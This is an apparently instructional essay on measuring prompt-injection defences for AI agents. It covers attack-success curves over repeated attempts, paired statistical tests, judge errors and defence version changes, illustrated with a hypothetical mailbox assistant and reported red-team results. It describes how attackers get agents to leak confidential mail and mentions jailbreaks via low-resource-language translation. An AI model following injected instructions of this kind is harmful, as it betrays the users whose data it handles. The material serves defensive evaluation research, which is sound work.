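Attempts succeeded at almost the same rate in coding and computer use, but the attacker breached a third of the coding scenarios and only one computer-use scenario. All of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from that scenario. Opus 5 in computer use therefore resembles defence A, with a single weak spot and no other known failures.

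The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. In computer use, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts when the model reasoned first and 6.21% when it didn't, but the attacker breached seven of the 14 scenarios with reasoning and nine without it. Reasoning therefore seems to have hurt when measured per attempt and helped when measured per scenario, though a gap of two scenarios could easily be chance. Shade also refines its attacks as it goes, so some successes may depend on earlier ones. Totals like these can't separate that effect from differences in difficulty between scenarios.

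An early example is CAISI's test from January 2025, in which the success rate rose from 57% to 80% when each of five attacker goals was tried 25 times. If every attempt had had a 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the cases that still resisted must have been much harder than average. CAISI's breakdown by goal supports this. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, but attacks that tried to steal large amounts of data rarely worked. The model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old, so the 80% is weak evidence about current models.

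For the mailbox, the engineers should draw a separate curve for each broad type of scenario as well as one for all 100. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than two larger Claude models on a Gray Swan benchmark, and that most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, where the agent operates a screen. With only a combined curve, a company whose assistant just reads and sends mail could reject Haiku 5.5 because of a weakness that hardly affects that assistant.

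### Beyond the last attempt tested

The company estimated that an outsider could make 10,000 attempts before anyone noticed, but the engineers can run only 300 per scenario. Fitting a curve to those 300 attempts and extending it to 10,000 may give a misleading result.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what such an extension depends on. They study an attacker who sends a model the same request many times and needs one harmful response. (They call the attacks "prompt injection", but the attacker adds text to their own request, so these are jailbreaks in the usual sense.) Let $P$ be the chance that a single response is safe. It varies from request to request, so they treat it as a random quantity. All $k$ responses to a request are safe with probability $P^k$, and averaging over requests gives

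$$F(k) = 1-\mathbb{E}[P^k]$$

This is the mailbox calculation with $P = 1-p$. When $k$ is large, only the requests with $P$ close to its maximum are still unbroken, so they alone determine the rest of the curve. Under an assumption about how requests are distributed near that maximum, the share still unbroken is approximately

$$1-F(k) \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

$\mu$ depends on the safest requests. If some are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the unbroken share falls as a power of $k$, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks it by the same factor. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of failing, $\mu$ is positive and the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially, which is much faster. $\nu$ is small if many requests are close to the maximum safety and larger if few are. $C$ is a constant.

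The two invented defences are extreme cases of this formula. For A, both $\mu$ and $\nu$ are zero and $C$ is 0.95, so the curve stays flat. For B, $\nu$ is zero, $C$ is 1 and $\mu$ is about 0.01, so the attacker eventually breaches everything.

In experiments on Llama and OLMo models, Halder and colleagues found that success grew slowly, following a power law, when they sent plain requests. Adding attack text made the growth exponential for the small model Llama-3.2-3B, but a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law even under attack. A curve fitted to one combination of attack and defence is therefore a poor guide to another, so the engineers can't assume that B's curve will have the same shape as A's, or that either will keep its shape when the attacker improves.

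The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows how much an attacker's success rate can depend on the number of attempts. For an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, the rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts, close to the reported figure, but 99% after 100.

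After 1,000 attempts, the success rate could be almost anything from 63% upwards. If the cases that survived 100 attempts are immune, it stays at 63%. If the unbroken share shrinks by the same factor from 100 to 1,000 attempts as it did from 10 to 100, the success rate reaches 79%. If the unbroken share keeps shrinking by the same average percentage with each attempt as it did between the 10th and the 100th, the success rate reaches 99.9%. All three fit the measurements at 10 and 100 attempts, but they assume different chances of success per attempt in the hardest cases. A test of 100 attempts can't distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in 1,000.

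Even a low error rate in the judge also adds up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly reports a success once in every 1,000 harmless responses, by attempt 300 it will have reported a false breach in 26% of safe scenarios. The curve then rises steadily towards 100%, and a fit would show a positive $\mu$ caused by the judge's errors rather than by weaknesses in the defence. The engineers can avoid most of this by checking each scenario's first reported success by hand. If that success is false, the run has to continue from that point.

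Results for adaptive attackers are even harder to extrapolate, because the attackers' chance of success changes as they learn. In the 500-round campaigns, critical leaks came suddenly after long periods with scores near zero, so a curve fitted to the earlier rounds would not have predicted them.

If the company needs to know what happens by 10,000 attempts, the attacker has to run that long in at least some scenarios. Runs that have already succeeded don't need to continue. The engineers can pick a few of the unbroken scenarios at random and let the attacker go on to 10,000 attempts in those. The other unbroken runs are censored at 300 attempts, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator handles the mixture correctly because the runs to stop were chosen at random. With only a few long runs, the right-hand end of the curve will be very uncertain, but it will be based on actual attempts.

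### Choosing a number to report

A curve is awkward to put in a headline, so testers usually reduce it to a single number. The most useful number is the height of the curve at a stated budget, such as "63% within 100 attempts", because a company can compare it directly with its own estimate of what an attacker could do. Its weakness is that whoever sets the budget can choose which defence looks better. A looks marginally worse than B at five attempts but better at six. The engineers should therefore fix the budget before the test and also report the height at one or two other budgets.

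The median budget to breach is the number of attempts at which the curve reaches 50%. For B it is 69 attempts. A has no median because its curve never gets above 5%, and most good defences have the same problem. The curve for Opus 5, for example, had reached only 2.0% after 15 attempts. A lower threshold helps, but evaluators must again choose where to set it, and their choice can reverse the ranking. Breaching 5% of scenarios takes one attempt against A and six against B, while breaching 10% takes 11 attempts against B and is impossible against A.

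The area under the curve summarises all budgets up to the limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the curve's average height, which is 5% for A and 37.2% for B over the first 100 attempts. Over the first ten attempts, the averages are 5% and 5.3%, and over the first 300, B's average rises to 68.6%. The area therefore depends on the limit as much as the height does, though less visibly. It also gives every budget the same weight, as if an attacker were just as likely to stop after 87 attempts as after one. If the company has a better idea of how persistent its attackers are, it can use its own weights.

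An average over attempts belongs on the curve only at one attempt per scenario, and it can give a different ranking from success rates at larger budgets. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives averages from OpenAI's own tests of injections hidden in outside content. The attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Anthropic's figures for the same models within 15 attempts are 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%, which is the opposite order. The two companies used different attacks and environments, which may fully explain the reversal. Curves that cross would also produce it, and averages alone can't rule that out.

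Some system cards have given outsiders little data for plotting success against budget. According to VentureBeat, neither OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 nor Google's for Gemini 3 showed how success rates change over repeated attempts. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. This helps someone choose between the two models but provides no figures to plot.

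For the mailbox, the engineers can publish each defence's whole curve up to the last attempt they tested, using a logarithmic axis so that both the first few attempts and the last hundred are readable. They should also state how many scenarios were still unbroken at each point, since the curve is less reliable where five remain than where 95 do. They can also publish the number of the attempt that first broke each scenario, or the attempt limit if none did. That is only 100 numbers per defence, and readers can use them to calculate other summaries.

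## Deciding whether one defence is better than another

Anyone can use the published attempt numbers to test whether the gap between two curves is more than luck. Suppose the engineers compare the defences at a budget of 100 attempts per scenario, and the attacker breaches defence A in 20 of the 100 scenarios and defence B in 12. Both counts would have been somewhat different with another 100 scenarios, or with another run of the attacker on the same ones.

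### The same scenarios for both defences

The most informative test is a paired one, which uses the same scenarios, attacker procedure and limits for A and B. Each scenario gets two independent attacker runs, one against A and one against B. The engineers should randomise the order. If they tested A in the first week and B in the second, an update to a rented attacking model between the two weeks would affect only B's result. They can shuffle the scenarios once and toss a coin for each to decide which defence to test first.

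The counts of 20 and 12 don't show how far the breached scenarios overlap. Suppose that they have ten in common:

| | B breached | B held |
|---|---|---|
| **A breached** | 10 | 10 |
| **A held** | 2 | 78 |

The two defences did equally well in 88 scenarios, so only the other 12 help to rank them. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, treats each of those 12 as a coin toss, equally likely to go against A or B if the defences are equally good. The chance that at most two go against B is then 79 in 4,096. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.039. If the engineers compared 20 of 100 with 12 of 100 as if the defences had faced different scenarios, the usual test for two percentages would give a p-value of about 0.12.

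The estimated gap is eight percentage points with or without pairing, but its 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 15 points with pairing and −2 to 18 without it. Separate error bars for A and B don't show this advantage of pairing. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson method for small test sets. That method gives a range of 13% to 29% for A's rate and 7% to 20% for B's. These ranges overlap, which a reader could wrongly take as proof that the test found no difference.

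Pairing helps because a scenario that is hard for the attacker under one defence tends to be hard under the other. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test typically needs 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. By the same formulas, detecting the mailbox's eight-point gap with 80% probability takes about 140 paired scenarios, or about 325 separate scenarios for each defence if the test is unpaired.

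With only 100 scenarios, the result is fragile. If the attacker had breached B in one more of the scenarios where A held, the p-value would have been 0.09. The engineers also need to use the exact test, because a common approximation gives 0.02 here instead of 0.039. Large tests can also produce p-values close to 0.05. Kotawala describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions, where the approximation gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact method gives 0.054. Whether a p-value lands just above or just below 0.05 should not decide which product to choose.

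### What varies between tests

The scenarios are a sample from everything an attacker might try, so a different sample would give a different result. The attacker's search also depends on chance, since a lucky early idea can shape the rest of it. The assistant picks its words partly at random, so the same e-mail may work once and fail the next time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds differences in hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure to these sources of variation.

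Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between test items from the rest. For $n$ scenarios with $K$ complete attacker runs at each, the variance of a measured success rate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

Here $x$ is a scenario's chance of a breach, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs of the same scenario. Extra runs shrink only the second term. If A's 20 breaches would occur in the same 20 scenarios every time, repeating the test adds nothing, and the engineers should write more scenarios. If every scenario has a 20% chance of a breach, running each one four times cuts the variance to a quarter. With several runs per scenario, the engineers should average each defence's results in each scenario and analyse the 100 differences between A and B, because McNemar's test takes only one result per defence in each scenario.

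A complete run is the whole attack, from its starting notes to its last attempt. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many responses within one run are not repeated trials of the procedure. Miller advises against lowering the assistant's temperature to make it less random, unless the tester wants to study the low setting. Lowering the temperature changes the system under test and can turn variation within items into variation between items, which extra runs can't reduce.

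Attempts within a scenario are not independent evidence, because they share the same mailbox, user task and goal. If a defence always leaks in five of 100 scenarios and never in the others, 300 attempts at each scenario will produce 1,500 successes in 30,000 attempts. Treating every attempt as independent gives a rate of 5% plus or minus 0.2 points. But the engineers have observed only 100 scenarios, so the margin is about 4 points.

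Scenarios can also be related. If the engineers built 20 mailboxes and wrote five attacker goals for each, one badly protected mailbox could account for five breaches. Miller found that grouping related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage. When Kotawala grouped another benchmark's questions by subject, the test was too small to separate six of nine pairs of neighbouring ranks, up from four without grouping.

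### Confidence bands and the choice of budget

The engineers can put a band around the gap between the two curves by resampling whole scenarios. They draw 100 scenarios at random from their 100, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. For each scenario drawn, they keep the complete results against both A and B. They then recalculate both curves and the gap between them, and repeat this 10,000 times. At each budget, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps forms the band. If the scenarios come in groups, such as five per mailbox, they draw whole groups instead.

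Two recent studies of language models use this method with McNemar's test. *ObjexMT* (2025) compares how well models recognise the aim of a jailbreak spread over several messages, and *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compares ways of asking multiple-choice questions. Both resample whole test items 10,000 times.

Resampling accounts for the luck of individual attacker runs as long as the runs are independent, but not for luck that affects many scenarios at once. For example, an attacker that carries notes from one scenario to the next might find an excellent template early in one test and never find it in another. With such an attacker, the engineers have to repeat the entire test several times, and McNemar's test on the individual scenarios no longer applies.

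The bands also tend to be slightly too narrow on small test sets. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 items, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value 92.5% of the time. This resampling method, called the bootstrap, also fell short of 95%. A band that only just excludes zero is therefore weak evidence of a difference.

The band's confidence level applies to one budget at a time, so the main budget should also be fixed before the test for this reason. The measured curves of two equally good defences will differ at some budgets by chance, and a tester who looks for the widest gap can mistake it for a real difference. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Ten points on the same pair of curves are closely related, so the risk is lower, but it is still above 5%. If the engineers want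 to test three budgets, they can apply Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three, raising 0.039 to 0.12.

Adding scenarios until the gap looks convincing causes the same problem. Kotawala had to roughly double the threshold for a convincing result on leaderboards where testers can stop at any time.

### When no attack succeeds

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. The usual error bars don't show the uncertainty in this result, because the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width and resampling the scenarios always gives zero successful attacks.

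If the attackers could breach a share $q$ of all similar scenarios, the chance of seeing no breach in 129 would be $(1-q)^{129}$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is 2.3%, which is therefore the upper bound on the true share at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation of this bound. It applies only to similar scenarios with the same kind of attacker and the same budget.

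The zero applies to Opus 5 with two added layers of protection, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attackers breached 11 of 129 scenarios, according to Anthropic's system card. If both tests used the same scenarios, all 11 results that differ favour the added layers, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.001. This is strong evidence that the layers help, but much weaker evidence that they stop every attack.

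Bringing the bound down to 1% takes 299 scenarios without a breach, and 0.1% takes almost 3,000. More attempts at the same scenarios can't replace additional scenarios. If B survives 300 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, the bound on the share of scenarios is 3%, not the 0.01% that 30,000 independent attempts would give. If neither A nor B has any breaches, the test can't show which is better.

### Errors by the judge

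All these calculations assume that the judge is right about each attempt. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, and $\alpha$ the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is, on average,

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each system correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of real successes against the first system and counts 16% of failures as successes. For the second system, the shares are 90% and 30%. Testing more scenarios would only make the false difference look more certain.

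Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the mailbox test, B's assistant might explain to its user that it refused to forward a message about a merger. A judge that looks for any mention of the merger would count that explanation as a leak. A's filter removes the attack before the assistant reads it, so the assistant has no refusal to explain and the judge cannot make this mistake.

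False successes add up over many attempts, so even small differences in the judge's error rates can matter. Suppose neither A nor B ever fails, but the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of A's responses and 1% of B's. If the judge's mistakes are independent, 18% of A's 100-attempt runs and 63% of B's will include at least one false success. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses, which concentrates them in fewer scenarios.

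Nguyen and colleagues report the largest discrepancy between judges. They translated 50 harmful requests into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three models. The success rate was 96.0% under a keyword judge, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under a language model with written scoring rules. The researchers read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Translation ranked first of eight attacks under the keyword judge and last under the model judge.

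The model judge may still be wrong, since nobody had checked its accuracy for this task. No one kind of judge is always stricter. A trained classifier scored translation at 62.7% and another attack, DeepInception, at 0%, while the model judge scored DeepInception at 37.3%.

For the mailbox, a program can search outgoing mail for the confidential message. This avoids most arguments about tone or intent but may miss a paraphrase. People who don't know which defence was used should check a sample of the program's verdicts, and the engineers should report the error rates for A and B separately. The sample must include attempts the program marked as failures. If 300 of these contain no missed leak, the zero-success calculation still allows an error rate of 1%, or 300 missed leaks in 30,000 attempts. Once the engineers know the error rates, they can solve the formula for $\alpha$, although the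 corrected rate is more uncertain than the measured one.

People can correct errors only if they all agree on what counts as a success. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) read 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three met their stricter standard of harm that someone could act on.

### Equal cost to legitimate users

Even if B's breach rate is still lower after all these checks, B may be the worse product, because it may achieve that rate by blocking ordinary mail. Most filters have a threshold, and a stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate messages. Comparing A at a lenient setting with B at a strict one therefore mainly measures the difference in settings.

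Tehabsim and colleagues deal with this by fixing the false-alarm rate. They tested jailbreak detectors, setting each one's threshold to flag either 1% or 5% of harmless prompts. This choice changed the ranking. On Llama 2, a filter that flags improbable text caught 17% of attacks at the 1% setting and 25% at the 5% setting, averaged over 12 attack families. MTK, a detector that examines the model's internal activity, caught 13% at the 1% setting and 57% at the 5% setting. The actual false-alarm rates differed slightly from their targets, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because the detector that caught fewer attacks had the higher rate each time. The attacks were published ones that weren't designed to evade either detector.

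Small differences in false-alarm rate can greatly affect a comparison between defences. For one attack family, MTK's detection rate on Llama 2 rose from 11% to 100% as its false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Reporting both false-alarm rates as "about 5%" would hide the reason for that change.

The harmless test material must also resemble what users send. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold at 5% on a tidy collection of written instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. After they reset it on real prompts, its average detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 97% to 57%. The engineers should therefore set thresholds on realistic office mail reserved for the purpose, then measure false alarms on other mail.

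A and B can have the same false-alarm rate and still burden users unequally, because A filters incoming mail and B checks outgoing mail. If an employee receives 50 messages a day and sends ten, then at a 1% false-alarm rate A wrongly blocks one message every two days and B wrongly blocks one every ten days. A better common measure is benign task success, the share of ordinary requests that the assistant completes when nobody is attacking it.

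*AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports this measure for ten defences. It separately reports the attack success rate and utility under attack, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes despite an attack. Utility under attack is less suitable for matching defences by how much they reduce the agent's usefulness, because an agent that obeys an attacker often abandons the user's task, so the result partly repeats what the attack success rate measures.

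A defence that stops attacks can also make an agent much less useful. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard, the filter that stopped every fixed attack in their tests, cut task success by a quarter to a half on every model because it also deleted harmless content that the agent needed. PIGuard would still have ranked first in a table that reported only attack success rates.

When engineers can't adjust two defences to give the same task success, they can plot attack success against task success for each. *PISmith* (2026) does this for seven defences on one small model, using an adaptive attacker and averaging results over 13 benchmarks. The defences that kept the model useful were easy to break, and those that resisted attacks made it much less useful. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports both measures for its own defence and ten others. AttriGuard was the only one to stop all four attacks completely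 while keeping task success good, though some rivals were slightly more useful. The four attacks were fixed, so this result is only weak evidence of how well AttriGuard would resist an attacker who adapts.

A single result for each defence shows only one possible compromise between security and utility. *Heads of Security* (2026) trains several versions of each defence on the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, with different learning rates, which control how strongly training changes the model. Each version gives a different compromise. On two of four benchmarks, for every compromise the older SecAlign offered, the new defence offered a better one. On the other two, the defences were about level. However, the plots use utility under attack, so they don't separately show how much utility each defence loses when there is no attack.

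Claims that a defence leaves usefulness unchanged need error bars too. *SecPO* (2026) compares a new training recipe with Meta SecAlign on two models and reports better security with stable utility. That is the right comparison, but the strength of the evidence for "stable" depends on how many tasks were tested. Suppose A's and B's assistants each complete 80 of 100 ordinary tasks. Five of the tasks are completed only by A's assistant and five only by B's. The measured difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. The engineers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, perhaps three points, and run enough tasks to rule out a larger one.

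For the mailbox, they can run A's filter at three or four thresholds and B's outgoing checker at the same number, then plot the share of scenarios breached within 100 attempts against the share of ordinary tasks completed. The attacker has to start afresh at each threshold.

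## When the defence changes during the evaluation

Each threshold of A's filter makes a different defence, so the attacker has to start afresh at every setting. The same is true when somebody changes a defence halfway through a test. Suppose the attacker has made up to 20 attempts at each of the 100 mailbox scenarios when an engineer notices that A's filter doesn't read attachments, and fixes it. The test then continues, up to a total of 40 attempts per scenario. The log now covers two defences, and a success rate calculated from the whole log can be wrong for both.

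### What makes a new version

Any change that can alter the system's behaviour creates a new version, even if the model's weights stay the same. In the coding test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the attacker breached Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios when the model reasoned before answering and in 38 when it didn't. Adding probes, which scan incoming data for hidden instructions, cut the number of breached scenarios for Opus 5 from 13 to 4. A result for either model is therefore incomplete without these settings.

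A defence that keeps a history stays the same version as the history grows. If it bans senders after three suspicious e-mails, for example, the list of banned senders is part of the mock state, which the engineers restore. The limit of three is part of the version, so raising it to five creates a new version.

The engineers need a record for each version, and they should write the version number beside every attempt in the log. For defence A it might look like this:

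| Item | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and dated identifier | Unchanged |
| Settings | Reasoning on, temperature 0.7 | Unchanged |
| System prompt | Full text and checksum | Unchanged |
| Incoming filter | Release 3.1, reads message text | Release 3.2, also reads attachments |
| Filter threshold | Blocks at a score of 0.80 | Unchanged |
| Tools | Search, read and send mail | Unchanged |
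| Hosting endpoint (the address where the rented model runs) | Provider, address, last check for silent changes | Unchanged |
| In use | 2 March, 09:00 to 9 March, 14:10 | From 9 March, 14:10 |
| Attacks that the developers have seen | A public collection | Also 12 e-mails from the test of version 1 |

### Four errors from joining the records

A figure that joins the results of two versions does not describe any system that existed. In the interrupted test, version 1 faced up to 20 attempts per scenario and version 2 faced the next 20, so neither version faced all 40. The joined figure also depends partly on when the engineer happened to notice the problem. If the engineer had fixed the filter after attempt 5 or attempt 35, the total would probably have been different, even though the two versions would have been the same.

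Most of the easy scenarios have also been breached and dropped out by the time the new version arrives. In the earlier example, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.10 in half the scenarios and 0.005 in the other half. Twenty attempts per scenario breach 48.7% of them. About 51 of the 100 scenarios remain unbroken, and only six of those are easy. Twenty more attempts on each, at the same probabilities, breach 18.8% of the remaining scenarios.

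The new filter has no effect in this example, because the attacker's chance of success in each scenario stays the same throughout. Yet someone who compares 48.7% with 18.8% will conclude that the filter cut breaches by more than half. Even a harmful change can look like an improvement. If version 2 doubled the attacker's chance of success in every scenario, the attacker would breach 27.8% of the surviving scenarios in 20 attempts, which still looks much better than 48.7%. If version 2 were instead tested from a fresh start on all 100 scenarios, the attacker would breach 58.5% of them.

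Now suppose that version 2 blocks every attack. The attacker has breached 48.7% of the scenarios by attempt 20 and never breaches another:

| What the attacker faces | Breached within 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| Version 1 throughout | 58.3% |
| Version 2 throughout | 0% |
| Version 1 for 20 attempts, then version 2 | 48.7% |

The joined figure makes version 1 look better than it is and makes version 2 look far worse. A company about to install version 2 would expect an attacker to breach nearly half the scenarios, when the correct figure is zero. The joined curve also goes flat after attempt 20, so a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that the remaining scenarios were always safe.

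By the time the defence changes, the attacker has learned from attacking the previous version. In one of the 500-round campaigns described earlier, a defence held until round 247. If its developers had corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt after round 240, the new version would have failed in its seventh round, and evaluators might have blamed the correction, even though the attacker had done most of the work against the old version.

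The defender may have learned too. The version record shows that A's developers saw 12 successful e-mails before they released the new filter. If the attacker keeps sending variations of those 12, version 2 will block many of them, but that is weak evidence that it would block an attack that works differently. Repeated tuning on test attacks makes this problem worse.

The loss of easy scenarios and the developers' tuning make the new version look better than it is, while the attacker's experience makes it look worse. The log doesn't show how large each effect is, so nobody can tell whether the effects cancel out, or correct the combined figure afterwards.

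### Closing one record and opening another

When the defence changes, the engineers should close version 1's record at the last attempt it faced. Its curve stops at attempt 20, and runs in which the attacker had not yet succeeded are censored there. If an engineer changed the defence because the attacker was about to succeed with attachments, censoring those runs makes version 1 look too good.

Testing of version 2 starts from zero on all 100 scenarios, including those the attacker has already breached. The engineers also retest version 1 alongside it, using the same paired design as for A and B. Retesting costs money, but it is needed because the attacking model, the judge or a rented service may have changed since version 1 was first tested. The engineers therefore need to keep version 1 working. If it ran on an endpoint that has since closed, they can still publish its old results, but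 only as a historical record.

Side-by-side tests also show which component made the difference, provided the engineers change only one at a time. The organisers of the e-mail contest did not do this, but Anthropic did in its browser test for Claude Opus 4.6, running each of the old and new models with both the old and new safeguards. The table shows the share of 389 scenarios breached within ten attempts, with reasoning off. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

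| Model | Earlier safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.03% (4) | 1.54% (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26% (1) | 0.77% (3) |

A company that replaced the model and the safeguards together would see breaches fall from four to three, and might credit both changes. According to the table, the new model reduced breaches and the new safeguards slightly increased them. The new safeguards also increased breaches with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from six to eight. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic had another reason to prefer the new safeguards, because they raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic.

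Some companies change their defences every week. They can still finish a test under these rules by freezing a copy to test while the product keeps changing. If a version lasts one week and the full test takes three, the engineers can lower the attempt limit for every version, but they will learn less about attackers who make many attempts.

### Three tests of the new version

The easiest way to test version 2 is to replay the attacks that beat version 1. This shows whether the developers fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The engineers have to replay each attack several times against both versions, or they may credit the new filter with stopping an e-mail that would have failed anyway.

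Replaying known attacks reveals little about how a defence will handle new ones. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but CAISI's success rate against it rose from 11% with existing attacks to 81% with new ones. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace environment and tried them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so the weakness was not limited to the workspace tasks.

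Newer models have since replaced the one tested, but the result is still a clear warning against judging an upgrade by old attacks. It doesn't show that the upgrade was useless, because CAISI ran these tests only on the upgraded model. The older model might have done just as badly, or worse, against attacks written for it. To find out whether an upgrade helped, testers have to develop new attacks for each version.

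The second test uses a fresh attacker, who begins with the agreed starting notes, a full budget and no experience of version 1. This is the result to compare with version 1's, because both attackers start with the same notes and budget.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a comparison of two model versions using human attackers. Gray Swan ran a one-week contest on 11 new scenarios, and the targets included Sonnet 5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The organisers hid the models' names and accepted at most one successful attack from each person per scenario and model. Attacks succeeded in 1.41% of attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and 0.19% on Sonnet 5. Most of the improvement was in coding, where the rate fell from 3.3% to 0.1%. The contestants may have encountered Sonnet 4.6 before, and they weren't limited to equal numbers of attempts on each model, but they attacked both versions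 in the same week under the same rules.

In the third test, the attacker keeps what it learned from earlier attempts, and the engineers report how many attempts that took. This is the realistic case for a product that has been on sale for a year. A result such as "22% within 100 attempts" should include "after 8,800 attempts against version 1", because otherwise readers may assume the attacker had no earlier experience. To measure how much the knowledge helps, the engineers can give notes from the earlier attempts to an attacker of version 1.

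With invented figures, the three tests might come out like this:

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the 20 e-mails that first breached version 1: number that work at least once in five tries | 18 | 1 |
| Fresh attacker: scenarios breached within 100 attempts | 20 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Attacker with notes from 8,800 attempts on version 1: scenarios breached within 100 attempts | 35 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

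The fresh attacker does almost as well against the new filter, version 2, as against version 1, so most of the new filter's great apparent success in the replay is against e-mails the developers had already seen. Version 2 does take away much of the advantage of an attacker who has studied version 1. This has some value, but it will fade as attackers study version 2.

Anthropic's coding test for Opus 5 is closest to the third kind. Shade, Gray Swan's attack tool, had optimised its attacks against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios, then transferred them to Opus 5 with 200 attempts per scenario. When the models ran with reasoning on and no added safeguards, Shade breached 23 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 13 against Opus 5, and its success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% to 0.56%.

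The comparison shows that an attacker trained on earlier models succeeds less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. It is weaker evidence about an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself, who could well breach more than 13 scenarios. Anthropic recognises the problem in a note on Sonnet 4.6, which was breached in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker had trained on that model, among others, so the company expects its rate to be higher and not directly comparable with the rest. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, Shade optimised directly against the test cases, and the number of breached scenarios also fell, from seven of 14 to one. The two settings differ in other ways, but the second result makes it less likely that the use of attacks developed on earlier models explains the whole improvement in coding.

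The 200 attempts also exclude Shade's earlier training. A reader can compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 under this attacker, but can't work out how long the attacker would need without that training.

### What to do with the old attempts

Restarting the count at zero can seem wasteful. By attempt 20 of the new count, the engineers have run well over a thousand attempts in total, and a statistician might reasonably ask why they should ignore the earlier ones.

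The engineers shouldn't ignore the attempts against version 1, which are still the best evidence about that version. Its curve remains valid up to attempt 20. The engineers can use the successful e-mails as regression tests, running them against every later version to check that an old hole hasn't reopened. The failed attempts show how long the attacker usually takes to find something, and therefore how many attempts the test of version 2 will need.

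The engineers can learn something about version 2 from the interrupted test if they plan for it. They can randomly divide the 51 unbroken scenarios in half, and let the attacker continue against version 1 in one half and version 2 in the other. Both halves then have about the same mix of easy and hard scenarios, and the attacker brings the same experience to both. If the two versions are equally hard for this attacker to break, the attacker should break about 18.8% of the scenarios in each half in the next 20 attempts. The result applies only to scenarios that have already survived 20 attempts and to an attacker who knows version 1, so it can supplement a fresh test but not replace it.

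More complex analyses can use all the data, as long as they keep a separate success rate for each version. They usually have to assume that scenarios that were hard under version 1 are also hard under version 2. The attachment fix could easily make that assumption false, because scenarios that were easy for an attacker who used attachments may now be the hardest. When there are few attempts on the new version, its estimated success rate also depends mostly on this assumption, so the engineers gain less from the old data than they might expect from the number of attempts.

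### When the changing defence is what matters

Sometimes a company wants to evaluate its response to attacks rather than any one version of its defence. Suppose two engineers read the assistant's logs every Friday and update A's filter. The company asks how many confidential messages an attacker could steal in 60 days. No single version lasts that long, and testing a frozen copy would leave out the updates the company relies on.

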